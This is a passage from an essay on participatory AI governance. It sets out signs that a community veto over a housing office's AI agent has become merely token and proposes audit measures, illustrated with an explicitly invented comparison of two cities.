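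Delgado and colleagues interviewed researchers, some of whom defended limited participation. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but that this was "better than nothing".

Some evidence supports this view. Mushkani and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. On past data, the algorithm gave organisations serving poorer areas with less access to food a higher priority than the human staff had given them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which people without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages.

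A result from Montreal is more mixed. Mushkani's thesis describes an image generator adjusted to the preferences of local people. When residents compared its images with the original's, they were neutral in 1,100 judgments, more than half the total. Participation improved the images when residents had a preference, since they chose the adjusted version 700 times and the original 300 times.

The defence is sound but limited. A two-hour workshop with neighbours might teach the housing office to write politer messages, which would benefit everyone who received one. But it would not help a neighbour who wanted no messages at all. The workshop becomes participation-washing if the office later cites it as evidence that the neighbours agreed.

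### How a real veto becomes a token one

One sign of a token veto is that its holders are asked too late. At a Model Cities meeting in New Haven, residents asked why they had had no part in drawing up a funding proposal. An official replied that they would be deeply involved once the money arrived. A housing panel is also asked too late if it first hears of an AI agent after the contract is signed. An outsider can check for this by comparing the date of the notice with the dates of the contract and the launch.

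One sign of a token veto is that refused proposals return without substantial changes. Suppose a panel has a 30% chance of approving a proposal each time it votes, independently of earlier votes. If the office asks five times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

One way to make a veto ineffective is to give it to a friendly representative. Officials did this when they recognised a new council of elders at the Philippine mine on Mount Canatuan. Birhane and colleagues trace the method to British colonial rule in Africa, which used local chiefs' authority to enforce its own orders. A milder version is to ask professionals instead of the people affected. Allegheny County reported six meetings to seek community input, but the outsiders its records name are service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families whom the tool scores are not listed as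 participants in any of the documents that Pandey and Saxena read. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how research projects recruit people, found a similar tilt, with 24 papers involving people who use a system's decisions and 14 involving people subject to them. An outsider can check who chose the representatives, who can remove them, and whether the representatives are themselves affected by the system.

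The office could make a veto token by penalizing people who use it. For example, it might let applicants refuse the ranking and then leave their files at the bottom of the pile. Sloane and colleagues make the same point about a smaller matter, saying that companies should not punish users for declining to write reviews. The test is whether people who refuse do worse than similar people who do not.

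**Burying the notice.** Birhane and colleagues observe that people cannot participate without knowing that they are participating, and people cannot use a veto they have never heard of. The number of letters the office sent is weak evidence that people know about the veto, and a survey of those who should have received them is better evidence.

The office could leave the veto formally intact but narrow its scope by moving activities outside it. If neighbours may refuse "reference requests", the agent could send "community surveys" instead. If the panel votes on new systems, the office could call each one an update. Colombia's Constitutional Court narrowed the scope of town votes more directly, by ruling that they could not block mining. An outsider can check for narrowing by listing everything the agent does and counting how much of it someone can still refuse.

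Routine overrides are a sign of a token veto. They can be judged by the share of refusals that are overridden and the reasons given. For example, an ordinance Detroit passed in 2021 requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, but it makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned against the city's use of facial recognition, objected that repeated extensions could cancel out the rule.

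Too many demands on people's time can turn their veto into a token one. Some Model Cities residents attended three to five meetings a week, and many did not know that they could claim babysitting and travel expenses. One woman complained that during the constant surveys the interviewer earned $3 an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day". After years of campaigning, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". An outsider can check how many requests each person receives, how much time she has for each, and what the city pays her.

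### An audit of two housing vetoes

These signs can be used as a yearly audit. The table applies such an audit to two invented cities with identical laws. In each city, the agent's plans would involve 4,000 neighbours a year, and neighbours who want no messages have to opt out. The warning levels are suggestions, and a city should set its own before it sees any results.

| Measure | Warning level | Sound version | Token version |
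|---|---|---|---|
| Panel refusals that stopped a proposal | None | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Time from notice to launch | Under 60 days | 120 days | 9 days |
| Yearly money for advisers the panel chooses | None | £40,000 | None |
| Panel refusals overridden | Over 10% | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Applicants offered a flat: those who refused the ranking, and similar applicants who did not | A clear gap | 24% and 25% | 10% and 25% |
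| Neighbours who knew they could refuse | Under 70% | 85% | 12% |
| Panel's time for each request | Under two hours | 4.8 hours | 24 minutes |
| Neighbours who refused | No fixed level | 240 (6%) | 24 (0.6%) |

The token office could make itself look good by truthfully reporting that its panel approved 57 of 60 requests (95%) and that 99.4% of neighbours did not object.

The audit found that the city council overrode two of the three refusals as emergencies. The office renamed the third rejected proposal and resubmitted it three weeks later, and the panel approved it. Both panels met for 24 hours over the year, but the sound office's panel had five requests to review, while the token office's panel had 60 and no adviser to tell it which mattered.

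The token office obeyed the 24 neighbours who refused messages, so it could also truthfully claim that refusals stop things. An auditor should therefore check whether refusals are obeyed for each kind of veto separately, because a city may accept losing one reference but override every refusal that would make it give up a system.

Some of the measures rest on very few cases. In the token city, only 20 applicants refused the ranking, and two of them got an offer. If refusing made no difference and each had a 25% chance, two or fewer would still get an offer about 9% of the time. When people are afraid to use a veto, there is little data about what happens to those who do. The auditor could read the 20 files, or submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant refuses. An override rate based on three refusals also means little unless the auditor reads the reasons.

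Adding the measures into a single score would be a mistake. A generous budget for advisers does not make up for an override, and a well-run panel does not help a neighbour who doesn't know she has a veto.

The auditor also needs a legal right to see the office's records. Oakland's privacy commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it had requested.

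*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that could serve as a format for the records. The ledger links each contribution to any resulting change and to a repeatable test, and it notes how the organisers recruited people and what they paid them. It also includes vouchers that let authorised community representatives pause one of a system's functions, but only within an organisation that has agreed to honour them. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban projects and has not yet tested it in a working system. The housing office could use such a ledger to record what each refusal blocked, for how long, and who lifted the block.

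If Pandey and Saxena are right, better records will not be enough. An office could log every comment about the wording of the agent's messages but have no box for "do not use this system". Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish dissent, including demands not to deploy a system. The auditor should also speak to affected people directly and send a few test refusals to see whether they are recorded.

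### Why a low refusal rate proves little

In the city with the token veto, 0.6% of neighbours refused messages. The rest may have been content, or they may not have known about the veto, found the form too difficult, or feared that refusing would hurt the family next door.

The survey helps separate these explanations. If 12% of the token city's 4,000 neighbours knew they could refuse, the 24 refusals came from 480 informed people, a rate of 5%. In the sound city, 3,400 people knew and 240 refused, a rate of about 7%. Informed neighbours therefore refused at fairly similar rates in the two cities, even though the overall refusal rates differ by a factor of ten. If everyone in the token city had known and refused at that 5% rate, the office would have received about 200 refusals. This estimate is rough because people who already dislike the agent may be more likely to find out about the veto.

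The auditor could get stronger evidence the following year by running an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the neighbours receive a plain letter with a prepaid reply card and the other half receive the usual notice. If 12 of 2,000 people refused after the usual notice and 130 of 2,000 refused after the letter, contentment could not explain the low refusal rate after the usual notice. If refusals were equally rare in both groups and most people in each knew about the veto, contentment would be a more plausible explanation.

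Panels need a different check, because an office that expects a refusal may drop or change a proposal before the vote, much as English wind developers stopped applying. A housing panel that refused nothing all year might still have had a lot of influence if the office withdrew two drafts and rewrote three after hearing members' concerns. The auditor should compare the first draft of each proposal with the version that reached the vote, and ask members whether they could have refused it.

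Fear is the hardest explanation to test. A reply card does not reassure a neighbour who thinks her refusal will count against her friends. The auditor would have to interview some of the people who did not refuse, in confidence and away from the housing office, and ask what they thought would happen if they refused.
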